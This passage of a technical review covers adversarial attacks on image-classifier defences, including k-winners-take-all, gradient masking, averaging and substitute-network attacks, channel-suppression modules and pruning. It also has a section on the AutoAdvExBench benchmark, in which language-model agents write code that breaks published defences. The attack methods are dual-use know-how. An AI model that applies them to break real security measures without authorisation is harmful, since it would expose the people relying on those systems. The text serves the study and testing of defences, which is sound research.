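where N is the number of outputs and γ is the sparsity ratio. A convolutional layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 positions has 65,536 outputs, and with γ at 0.1 it keeps 6,553 of them. All channels and positions compete in a single contest, which worked better than a separate contest in each channel.

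Suppose a layer has the outputs 3.0, 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5, and k-WTA with k = 2 keeps only the two largest. The next layer receives 3.0, 2.0, 0 and 0. If a small change to the image raises the 1.9 to 2.01, the next layer receives 3.0, 0, 2.01 and 0 instead. In a unit that adds the second number and subtracts the third, the sum falls from 2.0 to −2.01. With ReLU, which would let all four outputs through, the sum would fall only from 0.1 to −0.01.

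In general, when output j displaces output i, the sum in the next layer jumps by

(w_j − w_i) × x*,

where w_i and w_j are the weights on the two outputs and x* is the value they share at the moment they change places. In the example this is (−1 − 1) × 2.0 = −4. A smaller k makes the jumps larger, because only large outputs are then close to the cut-off.

The gradient does not show that a jump is near. As long as the output of 1.9 is among the losers, raising it slightly has no effect on the next layer, so its slope is zero. Xiao and colleagues describe the gradient of a k-WTA network as undefined, but strictly this is true only at the jumps. Everywhere else the gradient exists, but it is correct only for a tiny region around the image.

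### Why the jumps hinder attacks but not training

Xiao and colleagues argued that an attacker will meet such jumps almost everywhere. Their first theorem concerns one layer with random weights, as at the start of training. Multiplying every input value by the same positive number doesn't change which outputs win, so the theorem counts only the rest of the difference between two inputs. Let d be the size of that remaining difference relative to the size of the input, and let m be the number of input values. The two inputs almost certainly have different sets of winners if the width of the layer is at least of the order of

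m/(γd²) × log(m/(γd²)).

Ignoring the logarithm, a layer four times as wide needs only half the difference. In a deep network, new winners in an early layer also change the activations that compete in every later layer.

A smaller sparsity ratio γ makes each jump larger, but the formula suggests that it also makes jumps rarer in a layer of a given width. In experiments, robust accuracy under PGD peaked with γ near 0.1. Below that, both clean and robust accuracy dropped sharply.

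Training also follows gradients, but it works despite the jumps, and the second theorem gives one reason why. In a sufficiently wide layer, different training images have separate sets of winners, so training can adjust the weights for one image without disturbing the others. In practice the sets overlap somewhat, but a small change to the weights still affects few of them. The training loss is also an average over many images. Xiao and colleagues trained on 256 images at a time, so a jump of 2 in the loss for one image moves the average by less than 0.01. An attacker works on one image, so this averaging doesn't help them.

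Both theorems concern which units win. Neither implies that the network's answer stays correct when the winners change, and a sudden jump in the network's output can also make it misclassify an image.

### The original results

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and a bound of about 8/255. Xiao and colleagues ran PGD for 40 steps along with three other white-box attacks. They also tried a transfer attack computed on a different type of network. With γ at 0.1, the accuracies were:

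| Training | Activation function | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | Strongest attack tried | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.3% | 13.1% | 62.6% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 46.3% | 43.6% | 71.0% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9% | 51.4% | 50.7% | 73.4% |

With adversarial training, k-WTA seemed to raise robust accuracy by 7.1 points and lower clean accuracy by 4.6 points. At a sparsity ratio of 0.2, robust accuracy rose by 3.8 points and clean accuracy fell by 2.1. Robust accuracy rose more on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, going from 42.7% to 56.9% with adversarial training and γ at 0.1.

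A usual sign of gradient masking is that transfer attacks do more damage than white-box attacks. Xiao and colleagues found the opposite, even when they computed the transfer attack on a second k-WTA network with the same training. They also expected BPDA to fail because they knew of no smooth function that resembles k-WTA and could substitute for it. An attacker would also have to use the substitute in every layer, so its errors would build up.

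### Measuring the slope over a wider area

Tramèr and colleagues chose k-WTA as one of the thirteen defences they tested because it is designed to mask gradients. If it had worked, it would have contradicted the common view that masking is a fundamental flaw. They first ran PGD on the networks that Xiao and colleagues had released, with γ at 0.1, for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial inputs only by chance.

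They then plotted the network's output scores along a random direction from an image. Even over changes of at most 0.1%, the scores stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed roughly constant again. The surface resembles a staircase, where the slope at any single point is close to zero, but comparing the heights of two points several steps apart shows which way it rises.

An attacker can make this comparison by replacing the loss at the image with the average loss over random points around it. Averaging turns the jumps into slopes, much as averaging over many images does in training. The attacker can estimate the gradient of this average from loss values alone:

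gradient ≈ average over δ of δ × [L(x + δ, y) − L(x − δ, y)] / (2σ²).

Here δ is a random shift of all the pixel values, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a shift raises the loss and the opposite shift lowers it, the estimate moves towards that shift.

Tramèr and colleagues set σ to 8/255, the same size as the perturbation bound. They used 20,000 nearby points for each of 100 steps, or two million points per image. They describe the method as a black-box attack that works from differences in the loss, but the formula they print averages gradients at the nearby points. The distinction matters for a function with jumps, because every gradient on a perfect staircase is zero, so the average is zero too, however many points the attacker uses.

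The attack reduced accuracy from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinarily trained k-WTA network and from about 50% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained ReLU network had kept 43.6% accuracy in the original tests, so k-WTA removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. Adversarial training helps only if the attack used in training finds adversarial inputs. Xiao and colleagues trained with eight steps of PGD, which is a weak attack on k-WTA networks, so their network learned to resist little besides that attack.

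k-WTA had thus made the network harder to search without making its answers right more often. It may even have made them wrong more often, since Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the jumps create new adversarial inputs in regions where an ordinary network would be safely correct. Some later defences use masks that change smoothly with the input, which leaves a gradient for an attacker to follow and makes them easier to test.

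The original tests had other weaknesses. Two of the white-box attacks try to minimise the overall size of the alteration, so they weren't well suited to a bound on the largest change to any pixel value. None of the attacks restarted from new random points, although restarting can often lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more. The tests also included transfer attacks, but according to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best of these typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

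AutoAttack is only partly suited to testing this defence. Three of its four attacks rely on gradients at single points, which the flat steps make misleading. The fourth, Square Attack, avoids this problem because it doesn't use gradients. None of the four measures the slope over a wide area, as the successful attack did.

### Why one attack is not enough

The averaging attack would not have defeated every other defence in the study. One of them, The Odds are Odd, adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the output scores shift unusually. Existing attacks failed against this defence because the images they produced stood out. PGD produces images that the network classifies with abnormally high confidence, while attacks that look for the smallest alteration produce images whose classification a little noise can change.

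Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal of the attack instead of how it estimates gradients. They picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the image under attack until its output scores matched those of the ordinary image. The defence's designers had reported detecting 71.4% of adversarial inputs, but the simplest version of the defence detected only 17% of the inputs made this way. When the attack also averaged over the defence's random noise, the detection rate fell to zero, below the rate of false alarms on ordinary images.

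Tramèr and colleagues drew general advice from cases like these. An attacker should keep the attack simple, find the one or two parts of a complicated defence that matter, and check that a higher loss means a more successful attack. If gradients don't help, the attacker should try a method that only queries the network.

### Attacks without access to the network

White-box attacks had broken k-WTA, but it might still have been useful against attackers who can't see inside the network. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested this for nine defences, including k-WTA. Their attacker has some of the training images and can ask the defended network to label images. The attack has three stages:

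1. The attacker discards the true labels and replaces them with the defended network's own answers.
2. The attacker trains a substitute network on these answers, creating and labelling extra images along the way.
3. The attacker computes adversarial inputs on the substitute and tries them on the defended network.

The substitute copies the defended network's behaviour, including its mistakes, so attacks crafted against it should transfer better than attacks crafted against an unrelated network. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under one such attack, a variant of PGD in which each step keeps part of the previous step's direction.

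| Share of training images the attacker has | Undefended network | k-WTA network |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 77.5% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 33.9% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 18.5% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 14.9% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 13.5% |

The k-WTA network did worse in every row. When the attacker had all the training images but couldn't query the network, the two networks had nearly equal accuracy, at 38.4% and 38.5%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, k-WTA lowered accuracy from 11.1% to 6.3% against the attacker with all the data.

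Mahmood and colleagues attributed the poor results on CIFAR-10 to the k-WTA network's lower clean accuracy (87.5%, compared with 92.8%), which they blamed on differences between two software libraries. But a gap of about five points can hardly explain a difference of up to 26 points under attack. The extra adversarial inputs that Tramèr and colleagues suspected are another possible cause.

These results conflict with the transfer tests of Xiao and colleagues, in which ordinarily trained networks scored 62.6% with k-WTA and 18.9% with ReLU. The two studies used different network architectures and computed the attacks differently. Mahmood and colleagues also left out adversarial training to isolate each defence's effect, so they did not test the version of k-WTA that had looked strongest.

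### Contests within small groups

Local winner-take-all (LWTA) is an older method that divides a layer into small groups and keeps only the largest output in each. Xiao and colleagues compared it with k-WTA, keeping a tenth of the outputs in both cases. With adversarial training, LWTA had a clean accuracy of 71.4% and a robust accuracy of 46.6%, while k-WTA had 78.9% and 50.7%. The robust accuracies come from the same attacks that had overestimated k-WTA's robustness, so only the difference in clean accuracy means much.

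A later version, described in *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues, 2021), chooses the winner in each group of units at random. Training also determines which parts of each layer the task needs. A follow-up paper, *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis, 2021), added adversarial training with PGD and tested the networks against gradient-based white-box attacks and against black-box attacks. Both papers report state-of-the-art robustness.

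The random draw changes the problem for an attacker because a small change in the outputs shifts the average result gradually instead of making it jump. Suppose a group contains the outputs 2.0 and 1.9, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to e raised to its value. The 2.0 then wins 52.5% of the time. If the 1.9 rises to 2.01, the 2.0 wins 49.8% of the time. For a unit that adds the first output and subtracts the second, the average input moves from 0.15 to −0.02. Without randomness, the input would jump from 2.0 to −2.01.

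So the random version is smoother on average than the fixed one, and an attacker who averages over many draws should have a usable slope to follow. But part of that slope comes from how the input changes the odds of each draw. As with SAP, averaging gradients while holding each draw fixed leaves this part out. A thorough test would therefore also estimate slopes from differences in the average loss, as in the attack on k-WTA. Good results against PGD or AutoAttack alone would not be enough to show that these networks are robust.

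### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no fixed procedure can replace an attack designed for the defence at hand. An AI agent, a language model that can write, run and revise code, can study a defence and design such an attack, as a researcher would. Two members of the 2020 team later helped to test how well agents do this in *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The agents received the code of published image-classifier defences and 1,000 images to alter within the usual bounds. An attack counted as successful if it reduced accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy.

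The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from 46 papers. Carlini and colleagues started with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 distinct defences with public code, but they couldn't get most of these to run within a few hours. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

Language models asked to write an attack from only the code and the paper broke none of the defences. When they could run their code and correct it up to 30 times, they broke three in total. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack, and extend this to many steps. On the published code, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences respectively, so it broke about 21% of them. On the course exercises, Claude 3.5 Sonnet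 did best and broke 18 of 24.

k-WTA was one of the easier targets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced its accuracy from 85.0% to 2.0%, and three other models reduced it to 10% or less. They need not have rediscovered the averaging attack, since 40 steps of PGD had already left an ordinarily trained k-WTA network with only 13%. Published attacks may also have been in the models' training data, though Carlini and colleagues found that giving an agent the earlier attack paper did not help much.

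Many failures had little to do with security. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of the TensorFlow software library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Other failures involved the same difficulty as k-WTA. When a defence had a gradient that pointed in a useless direction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found a way around it. In one case it replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented gradient, the sum of the pixel values, which let the software compute a gradient but didn't help find adversarial inputs.

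In 2025, agents could carry out standard attacks on some unfamiliar code but couldn't yet do the part that Tramèr and colleagues had considered impossible to automate. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. Language models have become much better at long programming tasks since then, so agents can probably do better now than 11 out of 51.

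## Turning down channels that respond to attacks

k-winners-take-all keeps activations because they are large. A later family of defences keeps them because they seem relevant. A small module inside the network estimates how much each channel matters for the class in the picture and turns down the channels that matter little. Researchers train the module together with the network and nearly always combine it with adversarial training, so the question is how much it adds to a network that is already fairly robust.

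### Which channels respond to an attack

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) studied the 512 channels in the layer just before the final classification of a ResNet-18. They averaged each channel over all image positions and counted it as active if its average exceeded 1% of the largest channel average. They then compared ordinary CIFAR-10 images of one class with versions of the same images attacked with PGD.

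In an ordinarily trained network, the attack raised activations overall and spread them more evenly across channels. Channels that seldom responded to ordinary images of the class responded often, and the usual ones responded less. Adversarial training removed most of the difference in activation size between ordinary and adversarial images and narrowed the difference in how often each channel responded, but roughly 150 rarely used channels still responded to adversarial images.

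A rarely used channel isn't necessarily harmful, so *CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorted channels by the weight that the final layer gives them for the true class. Activity in a channel with a negative weight lowers the score for that class. In an adversarially trained network, around 150 channels near the bottom of this order were still much more active on adversarial inputs than on ordinary images. The network's robustness also varied widely between classes. Under 20 steps of PGD, it correctly classified 69.0% of automobiles but only 16.7% of cats. For automobiles, but not for cats, the most active channels also had the largest weights.

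This extra activity may be more a symptom of the attack than the reason it works. The final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the channels. An attack that lowers the true class's score has to raise channels with negative weights or lower channels with positive ones, so at least one of these changes will appear whatever the attack exploited earlier in the network. Only tests of the defended network can show whether turning the channels down helps.

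### CAS: one guess decides which channels survive

Channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), the defence that Bai and colleagues built on their measurements, gives a layer its own small classifier. It works as follows:

1. Average each channel over all positions of the image.
2. Compute a score for each class by multiplying the averages by learned weights, one for each channel and class, and adding up the results.
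3. Choose a class. During training this is the true label. At test time nobody knows the true label, so the module takes the class with the highest score.
4. Multiply each channel by its weight for the chosen class and pass the results to the next layer.

Suppose a layer has three channels, which respond to cats, backgrounds and dogs, and their averages are 3, 1 and 2. The module's weights are 1, 0.2 and 0.1 for "cat" and 0.1, 0.2 and 1 for "dog". The scores are then 3.4 for cat and 2.5 for dog, so the module chooses cat and passes on 3, 0.2 and 0.2. If an attacker shifts the averages to 2.4, 1 and 2.6, the scores become 2.86 for cat and 3.04 for dog, so the module chooses dog and passes on 0.24, 0.2 and 2.6. The module has increased the ratio of the dog channel to the cat channel from about 1.1 to about 10.8.

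In the original experiments, CAS raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 84.3% to 86.8% on clean images and from 46.5% to 48.9% under 20 steps of PGD (PGD-20). When Bai and colleagues kept the module and its training but left out the multiplication, accuracy under PGD-20 was only 44.2%, so the suppression seemed to matter. They also reported a gain under AutoAttack, from 41.9% to 44.7% at the end of training. The gain was smaller, from 46.6% to 47.4%, when they compared each network at its best point during training.

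Some of the other figures were suspiciously high. Bai and colleagues combined CAS with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the network for answering differently on an image and its altered version. They tested it with a many-step attack that uses the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) loss, which is based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. CAS raised accuracy under this attack from 50.9% to 67.2%, but the same network's accuracy under one-step FGSM was 65.2%. Higher accuracy under a many-step attack than under a one-step attack is a common sign of gradient masking. Under AutoAttack, the network's accuracy was 48.4%, only 0.9 points higher than without CAS.

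### Attacking the module

If an attacker makes the module choose the wrong class, CAS suppresses the evidence for the true class. Bai and colleagues tested this by running PGD on the module's own loss. The module still classified 48.0% of the images correctly, and they concluded that it was robust. In their main tests, they attacked the module and the final output together, but gave the two the same relative weight as in training.

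Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose the weight. Their attack raises the loss

1/(1 + β) × L(final output) + β/(1 + β) × L(modules),

where the second term averages over the modules in the network. With β at 0 the attacker ignores the modules, and as β grows the attacker increasingly ignores the final output. They put modules in the last two blocks of a ResNet-18 and tried several values of β, as well as attacks on a single module. They did this both for CAS and for their own defence, CIFS. Without either, the adversarially trained network scored 46.6% under PGD-20.

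| Target of the PGD-20 attack | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7% | 83.9% |
| Final output only (β = 0) | 88.5% | 52.6% |
| Final output and modules equally (β = 1) | 52.9% | 51.3% |
| Almost only the modules (β = 100) | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| First module only | 45.3% | 55.0% |

CAS did better under an attack on its final output than with no attack, but worse than plain adversarial training when the attacker targeted the right module. The worked example suggests why. While the module chooses cat, it almost entirely suppresses the dog channel before the final layer, so changes to that channel hardly affect the final loss. The module's choice switches abruptly, like the jumps in k-winners-take-all, and the attacker can't tell from the gradient of the final loss how to flip it. The module's own loss changes smoothly with the image, so the module is easier to attack.

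The same problem affects other defences that rely on inner layers. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *FACM* that when an attack has fooled the last layer, earlier layers often still hold good evidence for the true class, which extra classifiers can use to correct the answer. But an attack that targets only the last layer isn't designed to destroy that evidence. *LAFEAT* (2021) describes an attack that also uses the network's inner features to compute its steps. These features were surprisingly easy to attack in some networks considered robust, and the attack was stronger than the best existing ones against a wide range of defences.

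### CIFS: keeping the two leading classes

Channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS) also starts with a small classifier inside the network, but relies less on that classifier's first guess. Yan and colleagues take the two classes with the highest scores and define a channel's relevance as how fast the sum of those scores rises as the channel's activation increases. During training, they replace the highest-scoring class with the true label.

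A mask function then turns each channel's relevance g into a multiplier. One option is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−αg)). With α at 10, it turns a relevance of −0.5 into 0.007 and one of 0.5 into 0.993, so it is close to an on-off switch. Another is the softmax, which divides e^g by the sum of e^g over all channels, so the multiplier rises more gradually with relevance. Accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 46.6% to 49.9% with the sigmoid and to 51.2% with the softmax, which Yan and colleagues adopted.

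In the attacked example, cat and dog are the two leading classes. The module's scores are weighted sums, so each channel's slope is the sum of its weights for those two classes: 1.1, 0.4 and 1.1. The softmax multipliers are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, and the next layer receives 0.96, 0.20 and 1.04. The dog channel's lead is as narrow as before, and later layers can still output cat. The mask stays the same when the two leading classes swap places and changes abruptly only when a third class displaces one of them. This may be why attacks on the final output worked much better against CIFS than against CAS.

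Under PGD-20, an adversarially trained network ranked the true class first for 46.6% of images but in the top two for 71.7%. When Yan and colleagues used only the top class, fooling the module always fooled the network, and both had 47.2% accuracy. When they used the top two and attacked the modules, the modules' guesses were right 48.7% of the time, but the network's final answer was right 55.0% of the time. Using three classes was slightly worse than two under the strongest attack they tried.

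At the end of training, CIFS raised accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 44.7% to 48.7%. Most of this gain came from preventing overfitting. Late in training, adversarially trained networks tend to keep improving on the training images while their robust accuracy on new images falls. At its best point during training, the plain network scored 49.5% and the one with CIFS 49.8%. Stopping training earlier also avoids the decline, without an added module. With TRADES, CIFS lowered accuracy under the same attack from 48.8% to 43.7%.

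### FSR: repairing activations instead of discarding them

In *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) argued that suppression throws away useful information. Their module, FSR, scores individual activations instead of whole channels. A small network of three convolutional layers, the Separation Net, computes a robustness score r for each activation, which is used to compute a mask m between 0 and 1. The mask divides the activations f into a robust part, m × f, and a non-robust part, (1 − m) × f. A second small network corrects the non-robust part, and the sum of the two parts goes to the next layer.

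FSR needs the true label only during training. An extra classifier must predict the true class from the robust part and the most likely wrong class from the non-robust part, which trains the Separation Net to separate the two. The same classifier must also predict the true class from the corrected non-robust part. At test time, the Separation Net computes the scores directly from the activations, without first choosing a class.

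During training, Kim and colleagues add random noise to the mask using Gumbel-softmax, a method that approximates an on-off choice but still gives a usable gradient. At test time they fix the noise, which reduces the formula to a sigmoid, m = 1/(1 + e^(−10r)). This is the same steep curve as in CIFS, so most values lie near 0 or 1, but the mask still changes smoothly with the score. A white-box attack on the final output can therefore follow the gradient through the mask, which it cannot do through the choice of class in CAS.

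FSR raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.1% to 46.4%, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 81.5%. Kim and colleagues explain that ordinary images contain no malicious activations, so the module loses useful information when it searches for them. When they passed on only the uncorrected non-robust part, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 28.4%, which suggests how much an attacker could gain by inverting the mask. They report no attack aimed specifically at the robustness scores.

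### A3: the same module made better and worse

In June 2026, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues proposed a module called A3 in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. It can weaken (attenuate) or strengthen (amplify) the channels that an attack exploits. Attenuation is the defence, and amplification serves only as a bad example during training. A3 adds 0.27 million weights to a ResNet-18's 11.17 million, while FSR adds 1.26 million.

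A3 first averages each channel over the image and passes the averages through one layer of learned weights. From the results it computes a mask m for each channel, using the same Gumbel-softmax formula as FSR, so that channels with m near 1 are marked and the rest are not. Like FSR, it needs no label for this at test time. It then measures how much of the layer's activity lies in the marked channels. If a_c is the sum of the absolute activations in channel c, then

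s₁ = sum of all a_c, and s₂ = sum of all m_c × a_c.

The strength of the adjustment is

f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁),

which always lies between 0 and 1. Attenuation multiplies marked channels by 1 − f and the others by f. Amplification multiplies marked channels by 1 + f and the others by 2 − f.

The logarithms make a large difference. If the total activity s₁ is 1,000, the multipliers under attenuation are:

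| Share of activity in marked channels | f | Marked channels multiplied by | Other channels multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 1% | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

If the marked channels held half of the activity, the plain ratio s₂/s₁ would give f = 0.5, and the module would halve all channels equally. With logarithms, it cuts the marked channels to a tenth. But when the marked channels hold very little of the activity, here less than about 3%, the formula oddly makes the module turn them down less than the others, as the last row of the table shows.

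Two extra losses use the amplified version. The ranking loss is

max(L(attenuated, adversarial input) − L(amplified, clean input), 0),

where L is the usual classification loss. It is zero when the attenuated network does at least as well on the adversarial input as the amplified one does on the original image. If the two losses are 0.9 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.3, and training can reduce it by improving the attenuated version or by making the amplified one worse.

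The contrastive loss compares lists of class scores. Let S₁ be the similarity between the attenuated network's scores for an adversarial input and its scores for the original image. Let S₂ be the similarity between the same adversarial scores and the amplified network's scores for the original. The loss is

−ln[ e^(S₁/10) / (e^(S₁/10) + e^(S₂/10)) ],

which falls as S₁ rises and as S₂ falls. The total training loss adds the ranking loss and five times the contrastive loss to the ordinary adversarial training loss.

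### The 2026 comparison

Gonçalves and colleagues trained all four defences themselves, using the published code and recommended settings for the older ones. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255:

| Defence added to adversarial training | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04% | 49.12% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| CAS | 82.45% | 50.02% | 50.20% | 43.40% |
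| CIFS | 80.62% | 51.30% | 49.06% | 43.65% |
| FSR | 82.78% | 51.45% | 49.24% | 45.92% |
| A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

CAS and CIFS raise accuracy under PGD and C&W but lower it under AutoAttack. This suggests mild gradient masking, with an apparent gain of a point or two, compared with seven for k-winners-take-all. The losses under AutoAttack are also small, but both methods lowered accuracy in all 18 combinations of two network sizes, three sets of images and three forms of adversarial training.

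A3 raised it in all 18 and had the best result in 16 when compared with four other add-on defences. Its highest figure for CIFAR-10 was 51.6%, with a larger network. These experiments use no synthetic training images, so the figures are far below the best on RobustBench.

Each defence's reputation depends a good deal on who tested it. The next table shows the change in AutoAttack accuracy compared with plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percentage points:

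| Defence | In its own paper | In later papers, oldest first |
|---|---|---|
| CAS | +2.8 | −1.3, +0.1, −0.9 |
| CIFS | +2.2 | −0.2, −0.6 |
| FSR | +2.3 | +1.6 |
| A3 | +3.0 | – |

Yan and colleagues' figures, +2.2 for their own CIFS and −1.3 for CAS, come from 2,000 images and only two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Still, every defence did best in the paper that introduced it, and A3's designers reported its 3.0-point gain themselves. The baseline also varies. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, the plain network scored 41.9% at the end of training and 46.6% at its best point, a larger difference than any of the modules made.

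### How much of the gain comes from suppression

Gonçalves and colleagues also took the network they had trained with A3 and changed only what the module did at test time. This makes it possible to separate the effect of the training from that of the suppression, although they did not frame the comparison this way.

| Network | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.04% | 49.12% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
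| Trained with A3, module off | 85.11% | 51.56% | 51.62% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, amplification | 84.16% | 50.38% | 50.69% | 45.92% |
| Trained with A3, marked channels at zero | 85.04% | 51.02% | 51.22% | 46.55% |
| Trained with A3, attenuation | 84.37% | 58.66% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

With the module off, accuracy under AutoAttack is still 46.72%. Training with the module therefore seems to account for 2.44 of the 3.00 points gained, and weakening the channels at test time for only 0.56, or about 56 images in 10,000. Even amplifying the channels, which is supposed to make the network worse, leaves it 1.6 points more robust than plain adversarial training does. This split is an inference, because a network trained with the module may do less well without it than one that never had it. In that case, training would account for even more of the gain.

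Under PGD-20 the proportions are reversed. Training again adds 2.44 points, and attenuation adds 7.10. A real improvement in robustness of that size should also appear under AutoAttack, so most of the 7.10 points probably reflect a weakness of PGD. Other versions of A3 show the same pattern:

| Version of A3 | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.66% | 47.28% |
| Module after the first block instead of the last | 52.12% | 47.02% |
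| Plain ratio instead of logarithms | 51.95% | 46.85% |
| Hard on-off mask, which still weakens channels | 52.23% | 46.83% |
| Without the ranking loss | 51.41% | 45.41% |

Each of these changes lowers accuracy under PGD-20 by six or seven points. The first three lower accuracy under AutoAttack by less than half a point. Only the ranking loss, which acts during training, makes a clear difference under both attacks.

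One possible explanation is that the standard module sits directly before the final layer, where its multipliers also change the overall size of the class scores. PGD can raise the usual loss just by making these scores more equal. If all ten classes are almost level, the loss is about 2.3, even if the correct class is still slightly ahead. If two classes are level and the rest are far behind, the image is on the verge of a wrong answer, but the loss is only about 0.7. PGD may therefore use its steps to make the network less confident instead of making it wrong. The confidence figures are consistent with this. After 100 steps of PGD, average confidence in correct answers was 61% for the network with attenuation and 81% for the plain network. The C&W loss gives less reward for levelling all ten scores, and one of AutoAttack's losses ignores their overall size.

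### What an attack on A3 would look like

Gonçalves and colleagues ran the usual checks for gradient masking. Accuracy fell as they increased PGD from 1 step to 200 and as they raised the perturbation bound from 2/255 to 64/255. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks. These results suggest that gradient masking does not explain A3's robustness, but the paper reports no attack designed for A3 itself. This matters because CAS had also looked strong until Yan and colleagues attacked its module directly.

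The simplest attack would compute adversarial inputs with the module off and then try them with the module on. This is close to the attack that defeated stochastic activation pruning. Under PGD-20, the network without the module is right 51.6% of the time. If most of the inputs that fool it also worked with the module on, much of the apparent gain would disappear. The attacker could also add a term to the loss that pushes the mask towards marking the useful channels. When Gonçalves and colleagues inverted the mask, keeping only the marked channels and setting all others to zero, clean accuracy fell to 32.4%. Attenuating channels is gentler than setting them to zero, and it is unknown whether a perturbation of 8/255 can move the mask that far.

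Kim and colleagues fix the noise in the mask at test time, but the description of A3 doesn't include this step. If the noise stays on, A3 is a random defence, and a proper test would have to average over many draws of the noise.

### Whether weakening beats zeroing

Kim and colleagues and Gonçalves and colleagues both argue that adjusting the suspect activations is better than zeroing them, because these activations still carry information about the class. In A3's ablation, accuracy under AutoAttack is 46.55% when the marked channels are zeroed and 47.28% when they are weakened. But the network was trained with weakened channels, which may explain the gap. The marked channels also seem to carry little information, since zeroing them lowers clean accuracy by only 0.07 points compared with leaving the module off.

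For a fairer test, Kim and colleagues trained a separate network in which FSR discards the non-robust part. It scored 44.96% under AutoAttack, compared with 46.41% for the full module and 44.11% for plain adversarial training. This is the best evidence against zeroing, but the full module runs the non-robust activations through three more trained layers, which may help for reasons unrelated to saving information. When Kim and colleagues removed the mask and let the extra layers correct all activations, the network scored 45.47%, which is better than zeroing alone.

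A gradual mask also works better than a hard on-off mask. Kim and colleagues report in their *Supplementary Materials* (2023) that switching FSR to a hard mask reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.41% to 44.26%, almost to the level of plain adversarial training. In A3, the same change lowered accuracy by 0.45 points. Because FSR still corrects the non-robust activations and A3 still passes them through in weakened form, these drops reflect how well the mask trains, not the effect of zeroing activations.

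The evidence leans towards weakening the marked channels rather than zeroing them, by between 0.5 and 1.5 points, but none of it isolates that choice. Isolating it would require networks that differ only in whether they zero or weaken the marked channels, with several training runs of each, because differences of this size could come from chance in a single run. Zeroing was right in the toy model only because the defender knew which features were weak. A defender who has to guess may pick a useful channel, and weakening that channel does less harm than removing it.

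## Removing weights and neurons permanently

Pruning removes parts of a network once, before any attack, whereas the channel modules choose what to suppress for each image. Engineers prune mainly to make networks smaller and faster, but some researchers have hoped that pruning would also make networks more resistant to adversarial inputs. Standard white-box attacks are enough to test whether it does.

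### Pruning by weight size

The standard method is to train a network, set the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, and then fine-tune the remaining weights by training them a little longer. The share of weights removed is called the sparsity. Some versions remove whole filters instead of single weights, which saves more computing time but usually reduces accuracy more.

In the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues, this method would be a good defence. The best possible classifier there gives the strong feature a weight of about 2.94 and each of the 10,000 weak features a weight of only 0.06, so pruning by size removes weak features first. With the same attack as before, which shifts each weak feature by 0.06, the accuracies work out as follows:

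| Weak features left | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 99.4% | 7.3% |
| 500 | 95.1% | 88.9% |

Removing half of the weak features achieves little, because the other half still outweigh the strong feature. Removing 95% of the weak features makes the classifier robust.

Real networks behave differently. Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, tested nine pruning methods on four networks without any adversarial training. They repeatedly trained each network, removed half of the remaining weights and trained it again. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, when they removed the smallest weights across the whole network:

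| Weights removed | Clean accuracy | PGD, bound 0.25/255 | PGD, bound 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 68.5% | 34.8% |
| 50% | 86.2% | 69.5% | 37.7% |
| 75% | 86.6% | 69.5% | 34.7% |
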